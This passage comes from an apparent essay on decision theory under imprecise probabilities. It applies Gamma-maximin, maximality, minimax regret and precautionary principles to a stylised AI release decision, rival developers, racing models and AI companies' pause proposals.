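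In more complicated cases the formula no longer matches a single best guess, but one of the competition's judges raised another problem with it. Suppose three teams value option A at 6, 0 and 0, and option B at 2 each. The midpoints between the lowest and highest values are 3 for A and 2 for B, so the formula favours A. Now suppose the calculation also includes an unrelated project that will go ahead regardless, which the teams value at 0, 10 and 0. The totals are 6, 10 and 0 with A, and 2, 12 and 2 with B. The midpoints are now 5 and 7, so the formula favours B, although no team has changed its view of the difference between A and B. A developer could therefore reverse the result by choosing which unrelated activities to include.

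Vinding's broader idea does not depend on this formula, and other measures might avoid the problem. Another judge was unsure what it means to prefer one option to another by degrees, since the question seems to call for a yes or a no. The judges also worried that in practice the limits of a credal set are too vague to support even a partial preference. Vinding is right that maximality discards information about how much better or worse an option might be. But the developer still needs a further rule to decide what to do with a score of 0.32.

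### Permission is not a reason to act

A developer who shows that maximality permits full release shows only that no single alternative is better on every probability. Maximality permits limited release for the same reason, so it cannot explain why the developer chose one over the other.

*Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* shows that choosing arbitrarily among permitted options can lower expected value. In its example, someone thinks that one of two states has a probability between 30% and 40%, and will face an unknown choice among three options, with every combination of payoffs within fixed limits equally likely. If the person follows maximality and picks at random whenever it permits several options, their expected value is lower on every probability in the range than if they had always used a best guess of 35%. Maximality would therefore rule out following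 maximality in this way. The same result holds for E-admissibility.

The result depends on picking at random. Someone with a better way of choosing among the permitted options might avoid the loss, but maximality doesn't supply one. Thornley suggests using the probability a person would give if forced to name a number, and choosing the option that is best on it. This brings back the best guess, but only for choosing among permissible options. In the release example, a developer who wants a full release could still use 2%, and one who wants a limited release could use 20%, and neither would be choosing an option that Thornley's rule forbids.

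Clifton, who was also a judge, considers this too weak a basis for important decisions. For someone at a relatively responsible AI company, staying might be the best option on one reasonable probability assignment but terrible on another, which favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton would not let the first assignment override other plausible moral views about what to do. Similarly, full release is the best option at 2%, but at 20% it is worse than limited release by 11.

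## Gamma-maximin and precaution: choosing by the lowest expected value

*Gamma-maximin* scores each option by the lowest expected value in its range and selects the option with the highest score. In the release example, the scores are −10 for full release, 0 for holding back and +1.0 for limited release, so the rule selects limited release. If the only options were full release and holding back, it would select holding back.

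Plain *maximin*, an older and cruder rule, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignoring probability. The worst outcomes are −90 for full release, −11 for limited release and 0 for holding back, so following maximin means holding back whether or not limited release is available, even if the chance of harm is one in a billion.

Gamma-maximin gives the same result as maximin if the evidence excludes no probability, as Stewart notes in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025). It gives the same result as expected value if the evidence leaves only one probability.

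In the release example, every option's expected value falls or stays level as p rises, so each option's lowest value is at the top of the range, 20%. Gamma-maximin therefore makes the same choice as a single best guess of 20%. A single best guess can't always replace the rule. In Ellsberg's urn, the lowest expected values of bets I to IV are 2, 0, 2 and 4, so Gamma-maximin picks bets I and IV, the popular choices that no single probability can produce. Bet II is at its worst if the urn holds no black balls and bet III if it holds no yellow ones, so the rule uses a different probability for each.

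### The axioms behind the rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out what a person's preferences must be like for that person to be following Gamma-maximin. Their proof lets people mix two options by using a lottery with known odds to decide between them. In words, the axioms are:

1. *Ranking*: the person can rank any two options, and someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c.
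2. *Certainty-independence*: the person prefers a to b exactly when they prefer a mix of a and c to the same mix of b and c, for any c that has the same result in every state of the world.
3. *Continuity*: if a is better than b and b is better than c, some mix of a and c is better than b, and some other mix of a and c is worse than b.
4. *Monotonicity*: if the result of a is at least as good as the result of b in every state, then a is at least as good as b.
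5. *Uncertainty aversion*: if a and b are equally good, any mix of them is at least as good as either.

A person's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if, for some utility scale and some set of probability distributions, the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set. The set contains its boundary and every weighted average of its members. A sixth axiom, that the person prefers at least one option to another, ensures that only one such set fits the preferences.

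Expected utility theory uses a stronger version of the second axiom, called *independence*, in which c can be any option. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken it because it ignores hedging. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow look equally good, but either might have no chance of winning. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a chance of exactly 1/3, whatever the split between black and yellow balls, so people who dislike ambiguity have a reason to prefer the coin toss. Independence forbids that preference. It requires two equally good bets to remain equally good after each is mixed half and half with the bet on yellow. Mixing the bet on black this way gives the coin toss, while mixing the bet on yellow with itself leaves it unchanged.

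Maximality makes the opposite concession. It keeps full independence and gives up the requirement that a person can rank any two options.

The theorem does not show that a developer ought to use Gamma-maximin with the range from 2% to 20%. Its set of probabilities comes from the person's preferences, not from their evidence. The set can contain a single probability, so a developer who always acts on a best guess of 6% satisfies every axiom. The fifth axiom also assumes that people should never dislike hedging, which is already part of the caution that needs justifying.

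A drawback of weakening independence is that activities the choice does not affect can change the answer. Suppose a government is building defences that will be worth 80 if systems of this kind are harmful and nothing if they are harmless, whatever the developer does.

| Option | Lowest value without the defences | Total value with the defences | Lowest value with the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
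| Full release | −10 | 10 − 20p | +6.0 |
| Limited release | +1.0 | 4 + 65p | +5.3 |
| Hold back | 0 | 80p | +1.6 |

At every p, the defences add the same amount to all three options, so the differences between them do not change. Gamma-maximin nevertheless switches to full release. A defender could call this sensible hedging, since the defences make the harmful case less bad overall. But full release would still do just as much damage, and people can manipulate the rule as they can Vinding's formula, by choosing which other activities to count. Maximality avoids this problem because it depends only on the differences between options.

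### Weighting the best case, and minimising regret

A less pessimistic rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the two ends of the range. If w is the weight on the best case, then

score = w × upper expected value + (1 − w) × lower expected value

Full release scores 8w − 10(1 − w) = 18w − 10, which is better than holding back when w is above 5/9. Limited release scores 1 + 2.7w, so full release is the best of the three options only when w is above about 0.72.

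In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, the legal scholar Farber (2022) recommends this kind of mixed rule for potential catastrophes whose probabilities regulators cannot quantify. Farber calls maximin "a blunt tool" when precautions are very expensive, and values the mixed rule because it also guards against losing the benefits of the best case. But someone has to choose the weight. In the release example, a weight of w leads to the same decision as a best guess of 0.20 − 0.18w, so a developer who can't choose between best guesses of 6% and 8% will have the same difficulty choosing between weights of 0.78 and 0.67.

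*Minimax regret* chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, define the regret of keeping one option instead of another as the largest expected gain from switching, under any probability in the credal set. Switching from full release to limited release would raise expected value by up to 11, and switching from holding back to full release would raise it by up to 8. Switching away from limited release would raise it by at most 4.3, so the rule chooses limited release.

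| Rule and what it scores | Full release | Limited release | Hold back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: worst outcome | −90 | −11 | 0 | Hold back |
| Gamma-maximin: lower expected value | −10 | +1.0 | 0 | Limited release |
| Hurwicz with equal weights: average of upper and lower expected values | −1 | +2.35 | 0 | Limited release |
| Minimax regret: largest regret (lower is better) | 11 | 4.3 | 8 | Limited release |

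If limited release is unavailable, all four rules favour holding back, but minimax regret does so only narrowly, because the regret is 10 for full release and 8 for holding back. If the pessimistic team lowered its estimate from 20% to 17%, the regret for full release would fall to 7, and minimax regret would favour full release. Gamma-maximin would still favour holding back, because the lower expected value of full release would be −7.

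People have defended both maximin and minimax regret as the proper form of precaution, although the two can conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it, would be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or would fail. The lake's death counts as −12 and the chemical's side effects on land animals as −5. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if the chemical is added. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because the largest regret is then 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson sides with maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, while others prefer minimax regret because it takes account of lost benefits.

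### When one pessimistic estimate decides

The most common complaint about Gamma-maximin is that a single pessimistic probability can determine the choice. If the optimistic team cut its estimate from 2% to 0.1%, the rule's recommendation would not change. If a third team estimated 27%, Gamma-maximin would require holding back, while maximality would only permit it.

A developer can again reply that far-fetched estimates do not belong in the credal set, and defenders of precaution usually add a similar condition. Hopster writes that people should not take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe" and that a threat must be at least minimally plausible. But the limits of the set are vague, and under Gamma-maximin whoever decides whether the third team is credible also decides whether the developer may release anything.

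Farber defends caution more directly. When two models of a situation have completely different implications, people probably do not understand the situation, and it may differ from both models in ways nobody has thought of. This supports caution when the two teams disagree so widely, but it does not obviously support acting on exactly 20%, because a possibility that both teams missed could be better or worse than either expects.

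Critics also complain that worst-case rules ignore gains. This is true of plain maximin, which ranks an option worth 7 or 6 above one worth 15 or 5, in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Gamma-maximin does count gains, but at the most pessimistic probability. If a harmless full release were worth 24 instead of 10, its lower expected value would be 24 × 0.8 − 90 × 0.2, or +1.2, and the rule would favor it over limited release. The rule does ignore gains that only optimists expect. If economists' reasonable estimates of the value of a harmless release were 10 and 1,000, Gamma-maximin would use 10. Gamma-maximin can also lead people to pay to avoid free information, which matters when a developer can test a system before releasing it.

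### When every option could end in catastrophe

Worst-case rules work best when at least one option is safe. In the release example, holding back is worth zero at every p. But that value depends on the baseline, and holding back may not be safe if rivals go ahead.

*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, an entry in the 2026 competition on DiGiovanni's argument, considers a case where no option is safe. It proposes that people who can't tell whether a pause in AI development would do more good than harm should choose the option whose worst case is less severe. The number of bad scenarios each option has doesn't affect the choice. For example, the worst case of taking a medicine might be a long and painful hospital stay, while the worst case of refusing it is death, so the patient should take it.

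The essay applies this test to a pause. If development continues, the worst case is that companies build and deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices. If responsible companies pause, reckless ones may build and use misaligned systems anyway, and the responsible ones may release everything they have accumulated at once when the pause ends, leaving little time to handle it carefully. The essay treats the two worst cases as equally severe, so the test favors neither option.

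The essay tries to break the tie by asking how far practical measures could improve each worst case, up to a point it calls the "floor". Testing, monitoring and staged release could make continued development safer, while better safety tools, agreements and rules could do the same for a pause. The question is useful, but the essay leaves it to people in the industry, and the tie remains.

The tie arises partly because the essay compares only how severe the outcomes are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe has a value of −1,000 in either case, and that its probability is between 2% and 10% if development continues and between 1% and 8% during a pause. Leaving benefits aside, the lowest expected value is −100 for continuing and −80 for pausing, so Gamma-maximin favours a pause, while plain maximin treats the two options as equal. Gamma-maximin can therefore rank two options that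 could both end in the same catastrophe, but only if the evidence limits the probability of catastrophe under each. If nobody can rule out a very high probability for either option, the options tie under Gamma-maximin too.

### Precautionary principles and their conditions

Laws and treaties often express caution through a *precautionary principle*, which many people summarise as "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger statement, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in the United States, calls for precautions even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Neither version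 specifies how much precaution to take.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner made the idea more precise in 2006, drawing on conditions that John Rawls had set out for using maximin. Gardiner recommends maximin when all four of these conditions hold:

1. People cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or have only very unreliable information about it.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
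3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Suppose someone must choose between option A, which leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B, which leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If they knew nothing about the probabilities, choosing A for an extra $50 would be foolhardy. But if they knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million and that B would almost certainly lead to the slap, A might be the better choice.

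The first and fourth conditions are in tension because, as Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic must know something about its probability. A credal set removes this tension, because people can rule out some probabilities even when they cannot choose among the rest.

Frontier AI fits the third condition well, since many experts think human extinction is possible. The second condition is much harder to meet. Sunstein notes that eliminating the worst-case scenarios for AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Most people would care about the ten extra years of US life expectancy that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert linked to rapid AI progress. Someone who thinks caution would only delay such gains, however, might care less about forgoing them.

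Sunstein defends maximin against two common objections. The first, made by critics of Rawls, is that only people with infinite aversion to risk would use it. Sunstein replies that this assumes people have probabilities to act on, so it does not apply when they have none. The objection does apply to plain maximin if people know that a disaster has a probability of between 0.02% and 0.05%. Gamma-maximin avoids the objection in that case, because the lowest expected value of full release would be +9.95 and the rule would choose it. The second objection is that people's choices always reveal probabilities. Sunstein answers that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this does not mean that the dogs never face uncertainty.

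Sunstein also sets limits on maximin. If preventing a catastrophe costs almost nothing, the advice to prevent it is trivial, and if it costs a lot, the second condition fails. A society that spent heavily to eliminate every potential catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for very serious hazards that have a 90% chance of happening. Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by avoiding it. A new technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits, but would lose $10 million at worst, fails the maximin test but is probably worth allowing.

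By this standard, the developer has a good case for limited release over full release, since limiting release would give up 6 if the system is harmless and avoid a further loss of 79 if it is harmful. The case for holding back rather than limiting release is weaker, because the developer would give up 4 to avoid a loss of 11. Sunstein acknowledges that no simple rule settles the hardest cases, but he considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

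Not everyone thinks precaution should be a decision rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) holds that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does. *The precautionary principle* treats precaution as guidance for setting up a decision by properly listing the feasible alternatives and possible outcomes. The release example supports that view to some extent, because adding limited release as an option changes what Gamma-maximin selects from holding back to releasing something.

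### Stewart's two theorems

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that precautionary principles are incoherent, because precise versions conflict with other plausible rules of choice. His proofs assumed that people can rank all their options. Critics objected that precaution matters most when people can't do this, either because they face deep uncertainty or because the values at stake are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better than the other, but they aren't equal either. Stewart gives the example of someone torn between patriotism and pacifism.

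Stewart proves two similar results without that assumption. There is a finite set of possible states, and an option gives an outcome in each state. People may be unable to say which of two events is more probable. All Stewart assumes about their choices is that, from any finite menu, they find at least one option acceptable. The first theorem concerns two conditions:

- *Precaution*: take any option X that could lead to an outcome no more choiceworthy than a given catastrophe. If such outcomes are more likely with X than with Y, X is unacceptable in a choice between them. If such outcomes are equally likely with both, both options are acceptable.
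- *Covariance*: suppose X could lead to either of two outcomes, only the better of which is acceptable in a direct choice between them, and the worse one is more likely. If X′ is the same as X except that the two outcomes swap states, only X′ is acceptable in a choice between X and X′.

The theorem states that these conditions are inconsistent. Suppose X carries a 5% chance of a million deaths and a 1% chance of human extinction. Y swaps the states in which these outcomes occur, so it carries a 1% chance of a million deaths and a 5% chance of extinction. Both options have a 6% chance of an outcome at least as bad as a million deaths, so the first condition makes both acceptable. The second condition makes only X acceptable, because extinction is worse. This supports the fairly limited conclusion that a precautionary principle shouldn't treat all catastrophes alike, and Stewart accepts that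 defenders of the principle may want to drop the part about equally likely catastrophes.

The second theorem uses a much weaker form of precaution:

- *Weak precaution*: suppose Y is more likely than X to lead to a catastrophe. Y is unacceptable in a choice between them if each option has exactly one catastrophic outcome and neither of those outcomes is more choiceworthy than the other, if neither catastrophe is negligibly unlikely, and if Y is sufficiently more likely to lead to its catastrophe than X is to lead to its own.
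- *Trade-off*: there is at least one pair of options, X and Y, such that Y is acceptable in a choice between them even though Y is sufficiently more likely to lead to a catastrophe. Both options have the same possible outcomes, none of them negligibly unlikely and exactly one of them catastrophic.

These two conditions are also inconsistent. The proof is short, because the second condition says that there is a pair of options of exactly the kind that the first one rules out. The theorem's force therefore depends on whether people should ever accept such a trade-off. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, worth −90, +1 and +10:

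| Option | Chance of −90 | Chance of +1 | Chance of +10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 93% | 5% | −0.37 |
| Y | 3% | 7% | 90% | +6.37 |

If the extra percentage point counts as "sufficiently more likely", anyone who finds Y acceptable has to give up weak precaution. A defender of precaution could insist that only X is acceptable, but would then have to reject every other such trade-off, however large the gain. Appealing to incommensurable values doesn't help, because the theorem requires only that Y is acceptable, not that it is at least as good as X.

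The theorem doesn't rule out Gamma-maximin. With the known odds in the table, Gamma-maximin chooses Y, so it gives up weak precaution and keeps the trade-off. Stewart suggests applying E-admissibility first and then using Gamma-maximin to choose among the options that remain. In the release example, E-admissibility removes holding back, because it is never best, and Gamma-maximin then picks limited release.

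The first step changes the choice in Thornley's example, where two opposite bets on an obscure claim could each save 100 lives and a third option saves one life for certain. If the claim's reasonable probabilities run from 0.5% to 99.5%, the lowest expected values are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so Gamma-maximin alone selects the certain option. The combined rule removes that option, because it never has the highest expected value, and leaves a tie between the two bets. It is less cautious than Gamma-maximin, and some people would object that a large enough gain in safety should keep an option in consideration even if it is never quite the best.

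### Is the objection to ambiguity or to disaster?

Gamma-maximin leads to caution only when the probabilities are ambiguous. If the developer learned that p was exactly 8%, full release would have an expected value of +2, so Gamma-maximin would rank it above holding back. Someone who still objected to an 8% chance of disaster would need a different reason for caution.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, supplies one. On this view, reasonable people can give worse outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. For an option with two outcomes, the formula is

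value = worse outcome + r(chance of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r simply returns the probability, the result is the ordinary expected value. If r squares it, full release at p = 0.08 is worth −90 + 0.92² × 100, or about −5.4, and its break-even probability falls from 10% to about 5.1%. Unlike maximin, this approach takes some account of every outcome, so a large enough gain can still justify a risk.

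When a policy affects people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, Buchak recommends using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Buchak's later *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of caution is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of ambiguity. That seems right for people who would object to the release even if they knew the odds. Applying this caution still requires a single probability, so a developer with a range from 2% to 20% would also need a way to handle the range.

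### One release or a whole series

A precautionary principle can also give different answers depending on how many decisions it covers. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, points out that each new AI system may add very little to the risk of catastrophe, while all of them together add a lot. Suppose a principle forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe. It would permit a release with a 0.1% chance, but a hundred such releases, if their risks are independent, have a combined chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so it would forbid the series as a whole. Vredenburgh thinks the principle doesn't determine whether to assess each release or the series, and expects politicians to favour the short-term view.

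Gamma-maximin has no such threshold. If each release has a positive lower expected value and the effects of the releases add up, the series has a positive lower expected value too. But effects do not always add up. Vredenburgh compares some AI risks to a financial crisis, in which banks gradually reduce their reserves and the system copes until it meets a shock it can no longer absorb. If each new system makes institutions a little more fragile, the hundredth release could do far more harm than the first. A developer that assessed every release as though it were the first could find a positive lower expected value each time, even though the series as a whole had a negative one.

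## What happens if one developer holds back: rivals and the baseline

In the release example so far, holding back has been worth zero, which is right only if nobody else would release a similar system. A developer that misjudges this baseline can mistake a net harm for a net benefit, or the reverse, even if it knows its own system perfectly.

### A rival who would release instead

Suppose the developer can only release fully or hold back, and a rival has a similar system ready that it will release if, and only if, the developer holds back. The stakes are the same for both systems, +10 if harmless and −90 if harmful, but the chance that the rival's system is harmful, q, could be anything from 0.05 to 0.30. Holding back is then worth 10 − 100q. Assume for now that p and q are unrelated, so the credal set contains every combination of the two.

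The developer can score its options in two ways. The *total value* of an option is how good the result is on the original scale, where zero means that nobody releases anything. The *difference made* is how much better or worse the result is than if the developer had held back. For release, this is

(10 − 100p) − (10 − 100q) = 100(q − p)

| Score | Release | Hold back, so the rival releases |
|---|---|---|
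| Total value, lowest to highest | −10 to +8 | −20 to +5 |
| Difference made, lowest to highest | −15 to +28 | 0 |

Gamma-maximin selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Judged by total value, it selects release, because the lowest value for release is −10 and the lowest for holding back is −20. Judged by the difference made, it selects holding back, because release could make things worse by 15 and holding back by definition makes no difference. The two calculations use opposite assumptions about the rival. Holding back has its lowest total value when the rival's system is as dangerous as the evidence allows, at 30%. Release does the most harm relative to holding back when the rival's system is as safe as the evidence allows, at 5%, and the developer has kept it off the market with one that is dangerous 20% of the time.

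The other two rules give the same answer on both scales. Maximality depends only on the gap between the options, which runs from −15 to +28 on either scale, so it permits both options. A developer with best guesses of 11% for p and 17.5% for q gets −1 for release and −7.5 for holding back, and release is ahead by 6.5 on either scale.

### Making the world better or making a difference

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) examine how a benevolent person should compare actions. They define pure benevolence as preferring one action to another exactly when it is better for the world. Many people who want to do good focus instead on how much difference they themselves make, and assume the two are equivalent.

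"Making a difference" can mean having a large direct effect. In one of the paper's examples, a child is drowning and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to save the child, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who does it. A developer makes a similar mistake if it counts only the damage its own system does. It would then count holding back as causing no damage, however dangerous the rival's system is.

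The more plausible meaning, used in the table, compares the outcome with what would have happened if the person had done nothing. For people who go by expected value, this leads to the same choices as total value. But Greaves and colleagues show that it can lead to bad choices for people who dislike ambiguity.

In their example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball from each. Bussaba chooses an urn and wins if its ball is black, and Rochana chooses one and wins if its ball is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn does the equivalent of saving 11. Suppose the chance of drawing black from the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%. Each person can then expect to save 5 lives with the known urn, but perhaps only 0.4 × 11 = 4.4 with the unknown one. If both compare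 the urns by the lowest difference they could expect to make, they both choose the known urn, and exactly one of them wins, saving 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, and they would have been certain to do the equivalent of saving 11.

Neither has false beliefs about the urns or about the other's choice. The loss occurs only because each cares about ambiguity in their own contribution. Greaves and colleagues conclude that this attitude is in tension with benevolence, but they don't call it immoral, since benevolence may not be all that matters. A developer might also think that causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one.

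The difference an option makes also depends on what counts as doing nothing, just as Bewley's rule depends on what counts as the status quo. Greaves and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that it is clear what counts as doing nothing. If the developer treated release as the default, holding back could make things worse by 28, so Gamma-maximin would now select release.

A developer who cares about everyone affected should therefore use total value. But this doesn't make Gamma-maximin's case for release strong. Developers usually know less about rivals' systems than their own, so the range for q will tend to be wider than the range for p and reach higher. The rule will then favour release partly because the developer knows little about the rival, even with no evidence that the rival is more dangerous.

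### When the two risks are linked

Now suppose the developer has good evidence that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that q is 0.05 higher than p whatever p is. If p is 0.02, q is 0.07, and if p is 0.20, q is 0.25. The gap could be constant like this if most of the uncertainty is about whether systems of this type are dangerous at all, since that would affect both developers' systems. Release now makes a difference of 100 × 0.05 = +5 on every probability in the set. Maximality rules out holding back, and Gamma-maximin selects release on both scales.

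The total value of release still runs from −10 to +8. At −10, the developer would be choosing an expected loss of 10 over an expected loss of 15, and everyone would be better off if neither system were released. The developer could then truthfully say that release is better than the alternative, but not that the technology is beneficial.

The argument "if we don't, someone less careful will" is therefore much stronger when the two risks are linked. If they are unrelated, the developer's best guess might still be that the rival is more dangerous, but the evidence would not rule out the opposite.

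The comparison also depends on how likely the rival is to release. If the rival releases with probability r when the developer holds back, holding back is worth r × (10 − 100q). With linked risks and p at 0.20, that is −15r, compared with −10 for release. Release is better at every probability in the range only if r is above two thirds. Below that, holding back is better at the pessimistic end of the range, so maximality permits it again.

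The argument also assumes that the developer's release stops the rival from releasing its own system. Suppose instead that the rival will release whatever happens, two systems bring no more benefit than one, and a single harmful system is enough to cause the loss of 90. The developer's release then only adds a second chance of disaster. If the two systems fail independently at any given p and q, releasing makes things worse by 100 × p × (1 − q). With linked risks, that is between about 1.9 and 15. Holding back would be better at every probability, even though the rival is still less careful.

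Even where the argument succeeds, it rules out only holding back. If a limited release would also keep the rival out, it beats holding back by 85p − 1, which is positive throughout the range. The comparison between full and limited release is then the same as it was without a rival, and maximality still permits both. A developer can use a careless competitor to justify dropping its own safeguards only if keeping them would let that competitor in.

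### The "suicide region"

The rival in the example behaves mechanically. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two racing developers or countries that both choose when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The model uses five quantities:

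- V is the economic value of a safe AGI.
- I is the leader's cost of deploying it.
- π is the chance that it is safe.
- D is the loss each player suffers if it is not.
- S is the follower's share of V.

The payoffs are

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A catastrophe would hit both players, so its expected loss, (1 − π)D, appears in both formulas and cancels when a player compares leading with following. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect how valuable AGI must be before a player prefers to lead. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a player who holds fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives both sides a stronger reason to wait.

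Different comparisons give different thresholds for V. The figures in the last two columns are invented, with S = 0, π = 0.9 and I = 9.

| Who decides, and what they compare deployment with | Lowest V that justifies deploying | If D = 900 | If D = 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A racing player, with the rival deploying | I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π) | 10 | 10 |
| A player counting its own payoff, with nobody deploying | (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π) | 110 | 210 |
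| A social planner counting both players, with nobody deploying | (I + 2(1 − π)D) ÷ π | 210 | 410 |

Tan calls the gap between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". Suppose D is 900 and V is 100. The leader's expected payoff is 90 − 90 − 9 = −9 and the follower's is −90, so each player would rather lead than follow, even though both would get zero if nobody deployed. Doubling D only widens the region in which they deploy at an expected loss, without discouraging either of them.

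This result depends on the baseline. Racing players compare their own deployment with a rival's, never with a world where nobody deploys. Tan defends this comparison by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. A 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, starts earlier, when both sides can still decide whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible, but fear of catastrophe can restrain a race only in the second. Which result applies to frontier AI depends on how committed the rivals already are.

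The players in Tan's model also want the prize for themselves. A developer who counted everyone's gains equally would have no reason to go first if both players were equally safe, because the two payoffs add up to the same amount whichever player leads. It would have a reason if its own system were more likely to be safe. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sets it at D × (own chance of a safe system − rival's chance). With D at 900 and an advantage of five percentage points, the premium is 45, which exceeds the deployment cost of 9, so the developer would deploy first even if AGI had no economic value. The premium grows with D, so the developers most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to race, provided they think their own systems are more likely to be safe than their rivals'.

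### What the companies say

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on a version of this argument. In February 2026, it rewrote its safety policy, dropping a commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to carry out safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

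The policy separates absolute risk from marginal risk, which roughly correspond to total value and difference made. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the company uses marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it promises to delay until there is a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. This promise fits the argument from competition well, because while no rival is close, the baseline is a world without the system and competition is no reason to hurry.

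In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a way to change the baseline. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, discusses AI systems that could design their own successors and argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that institutions and safety research can catch up. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by only one company would achieve much less, because it would mostly change who was in front.

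The proposal depends on verification that does not yet exist. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs have many other uses, and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Weapons treaties show that verification is possible, but it took decades to build.

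OpenAI puts more emphasis on governments. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published a day before Anthropic's proposal, calls for a US federal framework that builds on state safety laws and for a stronger federal body to oversee frontier AI safety. Chan and O'Brien reported in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) that OpenAI believed no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI development. Five days later, its chief executive and chief scientist moved closer to Anthropic's position in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which described commercial and national competition as "hard to escape" and called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

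Both companies thus accept that the race may be going too fast, yet both remain in it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, the call for a way to slow down is in tension with OpenAI's other goals, which include building an automated AI researcher. The two positions are consistent, since a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone that it would not follow alone. But until governments regulate the pace of development, each company still has to decide its own. OpenAI's answer covers who should set the rules, but not what a developer should do before they are set.

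### How joining a race changes it

An obvious objection to these arguments is that every developer can use them. Tan interprets statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI as each expressing the belief that their own company is the safer one to lead. At most one company can be the safest, though the others could still be safer than some particular rival. Even so, a developer should be suspicious of a convenient belief that its competitors also hold about themselves.

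Such beliefs can cause a race even among developers who care only about total value. Greaves and colleagues show that people with identical values can end up in a prisoner's dilemma if they assign different probabilities. Suppose developers A and B each think their own system has an 8% chance of being harmful and the other's has a 20% chance. Whoever releases first keeps the other out, and if both try to release, each is equally likely to be first. The table below shows how A would score the possibilities, and B's table would be the mirror image.

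| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −10 |
| A releases | +2 | −4 |

A does better by releasing, whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. So both try to release, for an expected value of −4, although both would have preferred that neither did. Exchanging promises would not help, because each would still think it slightly better for the world to break its promise. They would need to share their evidence until they agreed which system was safer, or have a way to check and enforce an agreement.

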